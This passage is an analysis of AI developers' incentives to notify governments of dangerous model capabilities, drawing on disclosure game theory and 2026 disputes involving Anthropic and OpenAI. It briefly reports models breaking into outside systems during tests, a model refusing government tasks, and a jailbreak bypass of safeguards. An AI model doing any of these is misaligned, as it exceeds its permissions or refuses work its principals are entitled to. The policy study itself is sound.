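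The Pentagon formalised the designation in March under two laws, so Anthropic had to fight it in two courts. A federal judge in California suspended one designation on 26 March. In late August the judge ruled that it was "illegal and baseless" and was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

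The other designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, went to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court refused to suspend it while the case went on, though it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

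The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November. According to the firm, the judges gave weight to Anthropic's ability to influence the model through training and updates, and to occasions when the model had reportedly refused government tasks. Every developer trains and updates its models, so one that tells the Pentagon its model sometimes refuses instructions could be supplying evidence for a similar designation.

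### How likely is nationalisation?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of advanced AI project running by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no government would leave a technology so important to military power to start-ups. He expected an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with its big contractors than to a literal seizure. CIA director John Ratcliffe gave this argument some support on 30 June when he compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, which governments don't let private companies sell.

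After the Fable order, some observers believed the danger was close. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, feared that the government might be escalating towards "a forcible takeover of America's leading AI labs". He also thought a misunderstanding was possible and acknowledged that the White House might be right about the threat. He wrote this days after the shutdown, before the government restored access.

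Officials' stated aims differ sharply from what developers fear. The June executive order rules out mandatory licensing, and a White House official told Axios that innovation was the administration's first priority. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the Fable issue "should be easily resolved", and it was resolved within three weeks.

The law and the price also make a formal seizure unlikely. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress hadn't authorised it. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest funding round, roughly what the United States spends on defence in a year. The government would presumably have to pay a similar amount in compensation.

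Nationalisation looks remote for now, partly because officials have less need to own a company if they can decide when it releases its models, and to whom. One person familiar with the Fable order called it "a de-facto licensing regime".

Even a small chance of losing control of the company could outweigh the penalties for silence. Suppose that telling the government about a capability raises the chance of a takeover by one percentage point, and that a takeover would cost Anthropic's investors half the company's $965 billion value. Their expected loss from reporting is 0.01 × 0.5 × $965 billion, or about $4.8 billion, while the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Reporting would probably raise the chance of a takeover most if the model could automate AI research, since officials who believed the report would have the strongest reason to want control.

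### Making restraint credible

An analysis of the Fable order, written for the Atlantic Council think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department publish its criteria for restricting a model and that Congress then make them law. The criteria would specify which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal.

Published criteria would let a developer estimate its chance of being restricted, and let outsiders see when officials had broken their own rules. Officials could still break them, though doing so would be more embarrassing. The June order's clause against licensing was also public, yet ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to similar effect. A promise that limits one legal power gives developers little protection if officials can achieve the same thing with another.

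Clear criteria also have the drawback that appeared in the game. A developer whose model plainly meets the criteria for restriction learns that telling the government will bring one, so the criteria mainly encourage developers whose models fall short of them to report.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts two rules for deciding which models to restrict. Under an incremental-risk rule, officials restrict a model only if it adds materially to what attackers can already do with other tools. Under a capability-based rule, they restrict any model that has a sensitive capability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic would probably have kept Fable online under the incremental-risk rule. But that rule disadvantages the first developer to report a new capability, who faces a restriction that later ones escape. A capability-based rule treats early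 and late developers alike, but it restricts many more models.

The analysis for the Atlantic Council addresses the commitment problem more directly. It warns that companies may stop sharing information if their disclosures can trigger enforcement, and proposes that the thresholds for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer. If the government tested every leading model anyway and acted only on its own results, disclosing a dangerous capability wouldn't make a restriction more likely. CAISI would need far more staff for this. Disclosures could also still influence the results, because testers who have read a developer's warning know where to look.

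Staged responses work by making restriction less harmful to the developer. Officials might first ask for a fix, then limit the model to vetted customers, and suspend it only if those steps failed. Suppose limiting the model to vetted customers is worth 90 to the developer and 75 to the government. The developer then tells the government even if it is sure officials will impose that limit, because 90 is more than the 80 it expects from staying silent. The government is also less tempted to go further, since a full restriction would gain it only another 5.

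GPT-5.6 is the closest example. To choose a stage, officials would need to agree with developers on how serious a problem is. After the shutdown, Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic has an interest in such a scale because, by its own account, Amazon's bypass would score low on added capability.

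The officials who restricted Fable could reply that they proceeded in stages, since they spent hours asking Anthropic to act before sending the order. A useful system would need a minimum time for each stage, with an exception for emergencies, but that exception would again leave the developer of an extremely dangerous model with little protection.

How much a right of appeal protects a company depends on who hears the appeal. According to Amy Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026), the Pentagon reviewed its own designation of Anthropic in June and upheld it. The company complained that the department should have told it sooner. The courts were independent but took about six months to decide, and they disagreed. The controls on Fable and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, too short a time for an ordinary lawsuit to get far. Export law also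 exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of agency action, although a company can still bring constitutional claims.

A right to appeal would make the government's promise more believable only if an independent body could suspend an order within days. Developers would then have some protection against baseless restrictions but none against justified ones, so a developer with a truly dangerous model would still expect to lose its appeal.

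The analysis for the Atlantic Council recommends that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence. That would have made little difference in June, because the controls on Anthropic didn't last that long. The analysis also recommends that the executive branch make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a model, and send the finding to Congress within 48 hours. That would have forced officials to set out what they thought Amazon had found.

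None of these rules would have helped OpenAI, because the government never gave it an order it could appeal. Congress could require agencies that ask a developer to delay or limit a model to put the request and their reasons in writing, and to report it to congressional committees. Had such a rule existed, OpenAI and the White House would at least have had to agree on whether the company needed permission.

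## Leaks to rivals and messages to investors

A developer may trust officials not to restrict its model and still hesitate to tell them what the model can do. Rivals can use that information if they hear it. Investors and customers may hear it too, and they could welcome a capability that worries officials.

### The cost of informing rivals

A proprietary cost is the loss a firm suffers when information it discloses helps its competitors. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) showed that such a cost stops unravelling even when everyone knows the firm has the information. In the paper's model, a manager decides whether to publish news that affects the firm's share price, and publishing it costs a fixed amount. A manager whose news is slightly too weak to be worth that cost stays silent, and investors can't tell this manager from one with terrible news.

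We can add this cost to the earlier example, in which danger runs evenly from 0 to 1 and officials restrict models in proportion to the danger they expect. Every developer now has a result, and officials know it. Telling them costs the developer c, measured on the same scale as the restrictions. If developers with results above a cutoff t stay silent, officials assume the average for that group, (1 + t)/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way, so

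t + c = (1 + t)/2, which gives t = 1 − 2c

If c is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.8, and the most dangerous fifth of results stay hidden. If c is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses anything.

Officials here already know that a developer has run its tests, so they gain nothing by asking. But they can safely treat silence more harshly. If they announce that they will assume a danger of 1 for any silent developer, only results above 0.9 stay hidden, half as many as before. The silent developers' true average is then 0.95, so the policy is unfair to hardly anyone. In the earlier case, where some developers had no result to disclose, the same kind of harshness fell mostly on those developers.

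Verrecchia assumes the same disclosure cost for all news, but a more dangerous capability is probably also a more valuable secret. If the cost is instead a fifth of the danger level, it still averages 0.1, but the cutoff drops to about 0.71, so 29% of results stay hidden instead of 20%.

A notice could help a rival by confirming that the capability is within reach, so the rival can invest in it with less risk of wasting money. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. States that are certain they can build it are more inclined to race, while moderate uncertainty widens the range of cases in which a pause is rational. A notice may also give the rival an idea of how far behind it is. The training method would help a rival most, but officials rarely need to know it. They do need to know how the testers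 drew out the capability, which may reveal useful tools and prompts.

A public launch soon reveals much of this anyway. A notice that leaks two weeks before launch gives rivals a two-week head start, whereas one that leaks halfway through training might give them six months. Developers therefore risk losing the most to rivals when they give early notice, which is the kind officials most need.

### How a notice might leak

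Officials sometimes come from AI companies or leave to work for them. The government also relies on outside firms, some with ties to developers. Scale AI, for example, published a benchmark with the US testing center, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Nothing on record suggests that Scale has seen another developer's notice.

Public-records requests seem less likely to expose a company's test results, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the testing framework has so far produced mostly redacted pages, even though it sought the government's rules, which are much less sensitive than test results.

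Espionage is a more serious worry. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department houses the testing center. But a spy who wants to copy a model would learn far more by hacking the developer, which has the model itself. Developers also leak information by accident. A misconfigured system at Anthropic, for example, exposed documents about Mythos.

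There is no known case of a rival obtaining a developer's notice from a government. The closest cases are leaks about the government's own dealings. Axios learned from an unnamed source that officials had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and Senator Warner described a classified test of Mythos at a public hearing. Rivals could infer from either that a model was unusually good at hacking, but not how to build such a model.

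This absence is only weak evidence that notices are safe, because a rival that got hold of one would keep quiet about it. Still, developers told O'Brien and colleagues that they fear this loss, but they haven't shown that it has happened. The fear alone can keep them silent, since c in the formula is the cost they expect. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview itself to Google, a direct competitor, as a launch partner in Project Glasswing, which suggests that the cost isn't always prohibitive.

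### Speaking to officials and investors at once

A developer often wants investors to believe that its model is extremely powerful and officials to believe that it isn't. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked when a speaker with two listeners will tell the truth. Cheap talk means statements that the speaker can make without giving anything up and that the listener can't check. The table gives an example in invented units.

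| The developer's model | Gain if investors believe it is powerful | Loss if officials believe it is powerful | Net gain if both believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Ordinary | 50 | 70 | −20 |

The developer of the ordinary model gains less from investors because the product will eventually disappoint them. If the developers can speak to each audience privately, both tell investors they have a powerful model and both deny it to officials, so neither audience learns anything. But if each developer has to make one statement that both audiences hear, only the one with the powerful model benefits from claiming it, so everyone can believe the claim. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

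Researchers have found that a second listener can make a speaker less honest. A developer might admit to officials in private that its safeguards are weak, but deny it if investors were also listening.

Under the American framework, a developer can boast about its model in public and play down the danger in a confidential briefing. Officials can at least compare the briefing with the advertising, which investors can't do. A developer can satisfy both investors and officials by saying that its model is extremely capable and very well guarded, so officials should check claims about safeguards especially carefully.

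A firm may also have to address investors and rivals at once. *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) studies a firm that raises money while a competitor watches the terms. Good terms reassure investors but may also show the competitor how strong the firm is. Whether the firm reveals its strength depends on how the competitor would respond. A developer can boast freely of its lead if it expects rivals to give up, but it has a reason to stay quiet, even with its investors, if it expects them to speed up.

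### Are warnings a form of marketing?

Sceptics have accused developers of exaggerating danger to sell their models since at least February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. OpenAI released the full model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". His complaint was more about rules than sales, but he too suspected a developer of exaggerating danger for its own benefit.

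Mythos Preview gave sceptics more reason for doubt. Calling a model too dangerous for the public makes it sound impressive, and a waiting list makes it more desirable. The experts who told the government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at hacking also weakened any suggestion that nobody else could match what Anthropic had.

In Anthropic's defence, outsiders could check some of its claims. Software maintainers fixed flaws the model had found, and an American official confirmed that it had identified weaknesses in classified systems. Anthropic also gave up general sales of the model and offered partners free usage, which makes its warning more credible, though it lost less by this if it lacked the computing power to serve the public anyway. Evidence that the warning was true doesn't settle whether Anthropic's motive was marketing, because a company can profit from a true warning.

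OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra in September as its first model to reach the "Critical" cyber threshold, and limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The classification probably cost OpenAI less than Anthropic's decision cost Anthropic, because OpenAI could still sell a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Henry de Zoete, director of the UK AI Security Institute, gave the classification some outside support. He cited Astra when describing his institute's access to models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. But he was defending that access, so he had a reason to stress the models' importance.

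This evidence bears only on whether developers overstate capabilities in public. Nobody outside government can tell whether they also understate the danger in private, because their notices to government are secret. Published government test results would expose developers that exaggerated to investors or reassured officials too much, but the US testing center has stopped publishing its research.

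### What rivals do when they know

A leak could endanger the public as well as the developer if rivals respond by cutting corners on safety. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A high μ means that capability matters more than taking risks.

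The model also includes enmity, a measure of how much teams mind losing to one another, which is the same for every team. If enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster, and if it is 0, they don't care who wins. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
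|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When both capabilities are known, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, so the danger is greatest when the winner is weak. This happens only if every team is weak, which is rarer than two teams being close in capability when μ is high. The bottom row shows that openness can still be safer than secrecy when the teams are less hostile and skill matters less.

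In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager dropped the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model, each of two states has a chance of winning that rises with its lead, at a rate they call decisiveness. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their main illustration, the two are equally dangerous at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. Below that level, public knowledge is safer, largely because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

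Historical cases suggest that boasting can be as harmful as leaking. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping the United States would give up competing. Instead, the Americans built their own missiles faster. By 1961, when they discovered that they had overestimated the Soviet stock, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A developer that overstates its lead to investors could likewise provoke its rivals to speed up.

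These models don't quite fit a leaked notice. They compare cases in which both sides know more or both know less, whereas after a leak, rivals learn about the developer but the developer learns nothing about them. The models also treat capability only as a means of winning. But a developer that measures a dangerous capability can use the result to make its AI system safer, so the zeros in the table are not a reason to avoid measuring it.

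Experimental evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised their risk of a setback. Higher maximum risk didn't significantly change behaviour, and participants' attitudes to risk didn't predict it, so neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80 to 90% higher after the opponent had made one. Participants who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often, but that result was less robust.

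If real developers behave like this, a leaked notice that a rival has found a danger and stopped might calm them, but one showing that the rival carried on would alarm them.

### Which government hears first

Governments also compete for early notice. In late September 2026, news broke that the White House had asked to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models before the British institute did. The London newspaper City AM covered the request in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

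The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, distinguishes this claim to first access from the access that independent testers and defenders need.

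The American position has some logic. A model's ability to find flaws is most useful to the government that can repair its own systems first, and each additional office told about it could leak the news. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones. Governments also can't all be first, and European governments were seeking access to models like Mythos in May too, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

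Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, though it said it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as soon as possible. The dispute was mainly about access to capabilities, but incidents also influenced it. The news site enikos.gr noted that the request came as the White House was deciding how to handle models that had broken into outside systems, including an Australian government website, during tests.

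On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request and would not object to developers giving the British institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The conflict was public for less than three weeks. But officials can easily repeat an informal request, so a developer planning next year's tests can't be sure which governments it will be free to tell.

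### Making everyone pause

A developer that finds a danger and stops work falls behind rivals that carry on. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause work on that model and similar ones. Other developers would be told and would pause too, and nobody would resume until the danger had been analysed and adequate safeguards were in place.

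The proposal has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, submit to a shared auditor, or obey a law. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor particularly promising because one organisation would apply the same tests to every developer. They also warned that an agreement between competitors to stop work might break antitrust law, and suggested that separate agreements with a third party could avoid the problem.

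How much this helps the developer that reports first depends on whom the pause covers. Suppose that developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and its finding triggers a three-month pause. If both companies stop, it keeps its six-month lead. But the scheme covers only similar models, and a rival six months behind may not have one yet. That rival could then keep training and cut the lead to three months. Alaga and Schuett noted that lagging developers might even want to trigger a pause to catch up.

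The scheme also reveals to rivals that somebody has reached the capability, a fact a developer might fear leaking. Rivals might need to know the original model's design, size, training data or computing power to work out which of their own models count as similar. An auditor with access to every developer's models could avoid these disclosures by telling each developer which work to stop without explaining why, although the instruction itself would be a strong hint.

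Developers would also need to know quickly whether their rivals had really stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each prefer, once the risk is high enough, to stop if and only if the other does. If each firm learns immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. But finding out faster isn't always better, because when the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

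Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors joined it. Anthropic alone decided on its six-week delay in November, and its rivals had no duty to follow. A binding scheme would spread the losses from such a delay much more fairly. It would also give developers a stake in each other's test results. If they all lose money whenever an auditor finds a danger, they may prefer an auditor that seldom finds one.

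## Vague notice and the choice not to test

A developer that fears restrictions or leaks can tell the government something true but vague, or it can avoid finding out exactly what its model can do. Both are safer for the developer than lying, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is a crime in the United States.

### Why officials can believe only broad categories

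Officials can check at least part of what a developer tells them if it hands over its test logs or lets them test the model. A bare statement that the next model will be much better at hacking is closer to what game theorists call cheap talk, and officials have to decide how far to believe it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a speaker can convey through such statements to a listener who wants something slightly different.

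Suppose again that danger is evenly spread from 0 to 1. The government wants restrictions that match the danger, so a model at 0.6 should get restrictions of 0.6. The developer wants them 0.05 lighter, at 0.55. It doesn't want them lighter than that, because a disaster with its model would hurt it too. The gap of 0.05 is the developer's bias.

If officials believed any number they heard, a developer at 0.6 would report 0.55 and get what it wants. Officials would realise this and add 0.05 to every report. The developer would then report 0.50, officials would add 0.10, and so on, until officials could learn nothing from the numbers.

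Broad categories avoid this problem. Suppose the developer can only call the danger low (0 to 0.53), medium (0.53 to 0.87) or high (0.87 to 1), and officials set restrictions at the average of the range, which is 0.27, 0.70 or 0.93. If the danger is 0.6, the developer still wants restrictions of 0.55. Truthfully reporting "medium" makes them 0.15 too strict, but reporting "low" makes them 0.28 too light. The developer therefore tells the truth, because it has no way to understate the danger only slightly.

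The boundaries have to be in the right places. A developer whose danger level is exactly on a boundary, a, must be indifferent between the two messages. If the range below the boundary has width w₁ and the range above it has width w₂, officials respond with a − w₁/2 to the lower message and a + w₂/2 to the higher one. The developer is indifferent when the level it wants, a − 0.05, is halfway between them:

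a − 0.05 = a + (w₂ − w₁)/4, which gives w₁ − w₂ = 0.2

Each range must therefore be 0.2 narrower than the one below it. If the narrowest has width w, three ranges fill the scale when w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) = 1, so w is about 0.13. Four ranges are impossible because 4w + 1.2 = 1 would make w negative. With a bias of 0.25, each range would have to be narrower than the one below it by 1, the width of the whole scale, so there is no room for a second message and the developer conveys nothing.

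The last column of the table shows how much the messages reduce officials' average squared error, compared with hearing nothing.

| Developer's bias | Most messages officials can believe | Ranges they cover | Reduction in officials' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | From 0.26 wide at the safe end to 0.02 at the dangerous end | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.53, 0.53–0.87, 0.87–1 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0–0.7, 0.7–1 | 63% |
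| 0.20 | 2 | 0–0.9, 0.9–1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0–1 | 0% |

The reassuring message always covers the widest range of danger levels, because a developer that wants lighter restrictions has a reason to play down the danger. It has no reason to exaggerate, so officials can take an alarming message more literally. With a bias of 0.05, a developer that reports low danger may have a model anywhere in the lower half of the scale.

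A vague notice can be quite useful, and it may be the most that officials would believe without evidence. But this is the best case. Officials may also ignore everything they hear, and then developers have no reason to choose their words carefully.

Nobody has measured the bias of a real developer. It is probably small for the weaknesses in cryptography that American developers disclosed in the autumn, because those weaknesses threatened the developers' own systems. It is larger if a developer thinks officials overreact, as Anthropic did in June. If a developer wanted the lightest possible restrictions no matter how dangerous its model was, it would always send the most reassuring message, and officials would learn nothing from it.

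Officials can get more detail by asking for facts they can check. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions about the models that developers use for their own research, including how far those models surpass the public ones in areas such as hacking, how they score on named benchmarks, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Under its proposal, developers would publish summaries and give regulators the sensitive details in private. The paper points out that California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice currently call for reports on internal use without specifying what developers must disclose. A developer may be able to comply with a very general summary.

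### What developers' frameworks promise

Safety frameworks rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", in which reaching a set capability threshold triggers a set response. The thresholds work like the categories in the example. OpenAI's cyber thresholds, "High" and "Critical", divide models into three groups, so an official who hears that a model is "Critical" learns something about its capabilities without seeing test results. But officials can count on hearing this only if the developer has promised to tell them.

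Anthropic used to make such a promise. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, committed it to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has no such clause. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February and probably dropped the clause then, since the changelog entries for later versions don't mention its removal.

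The table compares the two versions of Anthropic's framework with the 2025 frameworks of four other developers. Developers revise these documents often, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so the other developers' wording may have changed since.

| Framework | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Content | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | A model needs more than second-level safeguards | "A relevant U.S. Government entity" | None | Not specified | "Will" |
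| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | None for telling a government | The public, through risk reports | Every 3–6 months, or 30 days for some internal models | Capabilities, safeguards and overall risk | "Will" |
| OpenAI (2025) | Major releases, but not reaching "Critical" | The public | None | Scope of testing, results and reasons for release | "Will" for publication only |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | A critical capability level that poses a material risk to public safety | "Appropriate government authorities" | None | Listed types of information | "Aim to" |
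| Meta (2025) | No firm trigger | Not specified | None | Not specified | No firm promise |
| xAI (August 2025) | xAI's discretion | Law enforcement and "appropriate government agencies" | None | Includes unredacted versions of its publications | "May" |

Anthropic's newer policy gives the public much more information than the old clause gave the government. Every three to six months, the company now publishes a risk report on its models' capabilities, its safeguards and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated AI research or from pursuing harmful goals of its own, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

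These reports may still come too late or leave out what officials need. The 30-day rule doesn't cover an internal model that is good at designing biological weapons, so Anthropic could keep that finding to itself until release without breaking the policy. The policy commits the company to share the most worrying routes to new biological and chemical weapons "with policymakers", along with advice on detecting them, but sets no deadline. None of the policy's four capability thresholds covers hacking, the subject of Anthropic's best-known warning.

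To get its models back on the market, Anthropic promised in June, among other things, to give government testers early access. These promises may have made up for the missing clause. No comparable promises from its rivals are on record.

Google DeepMind's clause depends on the company's own judgement of whether a model has reached the capability level and whether this creates a material risk to the public. If DeepMind believes its safeguards have removed the risk, it can decide that it has nothing to share. In February 2025, xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately", mainly about incidents, but in August it weakened this to "we may notify".

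### How researchers graded the promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a non-profit. They scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Saying that a company "will" do something earned a higher score than saying it "may". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

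The total scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. Two of the criteria are about notice:

| Developer | Shares test results, including telling authorities when a model crosses a threshold | Shares information with other developers and governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 50% |
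| Meta | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 25% | 25% |

OpenAI's 75% doesn't mean that it promised to notify the government, because that criterion also rewards publishing results, which OpenAI did promise to do. Stelling and colleagues noted that OpenAI made no commitment to alert anyone if a model reached "Critical". Its 10% on the other criterion is a better guide to what a government could expect to hear. Anthropic's two scores of 90% are out of date because they are for version 2.2, which included a clause that has since been deleted.

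The scores also rate developers' promises, not their conduct. Stelling and colleagues recount that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results. OpenAI, which scored 10%, gave officials a preview of GPT-5.6 and let them test it before the public launch. A developer may promise less because it takes its promises seriously, particularly now that California can fine it for breaking them.

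Some of the grading is debatable too, such as whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, which scored 90% for sharing information. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this connection and published their reasoning for every score.

### Broad and narrow triggers

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping their wording flexible. Tests go out of date quickly, and a developer that promised in 2025 to notify the government whenever a model reached a certain score might by now be reporting every model it trains. Anthropic says in its current policy that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A fixed trigger also gives developers an incentive to train models that stay just below it.

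The Frontier Model Forum also warns that laws with overly broad triggers for mandatory reporting could discourage developers from volunteering early warnings. If telling an agency about a worrying sign might create a legal duty to file a formal report, a developer's lawyers will probably advise it to say less. Broad triggers could also bury serious reports under trivial ones.

The Forum discusses triggers for incident reports, not for notice of capabilities. Its members would have to obey any mandatory rules, so it has an interest in keeping those rules narrow, and it presents no data on how often broad rules have silenced anyone. But the mechanism is plausible and would probably work the same way for capabilities.

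How much a broad trigger helps depends on how well officials can handle the reports it produces. Suppose developers make ten findings in a year that officials urgently need to know about. A narrow trigger produces ten reports, six of them about those findings. A broad trigger produces 500 reports that include all ten findings. If officials have time to study only 100 reports and choose them at random, they will find two of the ten on average, compared with six under the narrow trigger. The broad trigger is more useful if they can quickly and reliably identify the important reports.

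The Forum also warns that vague definitions lead companies to interpret the same rule differently, which makes their reports hard to compare. The warning applies equally to its members' voluntary clauses. An official who hears from Anthropic but not from Google DeepMind can't tell whether DeepMind's model is safer or whether the two companies set different thresholds for reporting.

Separating reporting from restriction can make a broad trigger more acceptable. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how a government-run project to build human-level AI should handle warnings from its own technical staff. She recommends that staff report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. The threshold for reporting a capability should be well below the threshold for stopping work.

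Private developers might accept a similar rule more readily than one that links reporting to restriction. If every developer files a report each quarter and most reports lead to no action, filing one isn't an admission that a model should be restricted. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the developer and the government disagree less about the right response to an early report, so the developer can be more precise.

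### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A more precise duty to disclose what testers find gives a developer a stronger reason not to test. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) analyses a seller who can test a product without buyers knowing. If the law lets the seller hide a bad result, a free test can only help, so buyers assume that the seller has run it. They don't believe a seller who claims not to have tested, and they treat silence as a sign of a bad result, which pushes sellers to disclose. If the law requires the seller to disclose any result, testing becomes risky. Buyers then have a reason to believe a seller who truthfully says that it hasn't tested, so the duty may leave them knowing less.

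Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, considered tests that cost money. A seller may have skipped such a test to save money, so its silence is harder to interpret. Shavell found that sellers tend to gather too much information when they are free to hide it, because part of what they pay for is the chance to reveal only good news. He still favoured requiring sellers to disclose information that is useful to society, such as whether a basement leaks.

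Polinsky and Shavell (2012) applied the same reasoning to dangerous products in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. A duty to disclose helps consumers if firms already have the information. But firms learn less about their products' risks under such a duty, because they can no longer keep quiet about bad results, and consumers may end up worse off. A firm gains nothing by leaving consumers unaware of a risk if it must pay for all the harm its products cause, whether or not it was careless. The problem then disappears, but AI developers rarely face such full liability.

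Suppose a developer must report any dangerous capability it finds. It thinks there is a 10% chance that a thorough test would reveal one, and that the resulting restrictions would cost it $500 million. Testing would therefore cost it an average of $50 million in restrictions (0.1 × $500 million), plus $2 million to run the test. If officials leave untested models alone, the developer saves $52 million on average by not testing.

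Officials can change this by restricting untested models. The table shows what two developers would do. One sees a 10% chance of a bad result, while the other already has suspicions and puts the chance at 40%. Testing costs the second developer $202 million on average.

| How officials treat an untested model | Cost of not testing | Developer that sees a 10% chance | Developer that sees a 40% chance |
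|---|---|---|---|
| As safe | $0 | Doesn't test | Doesn't test |
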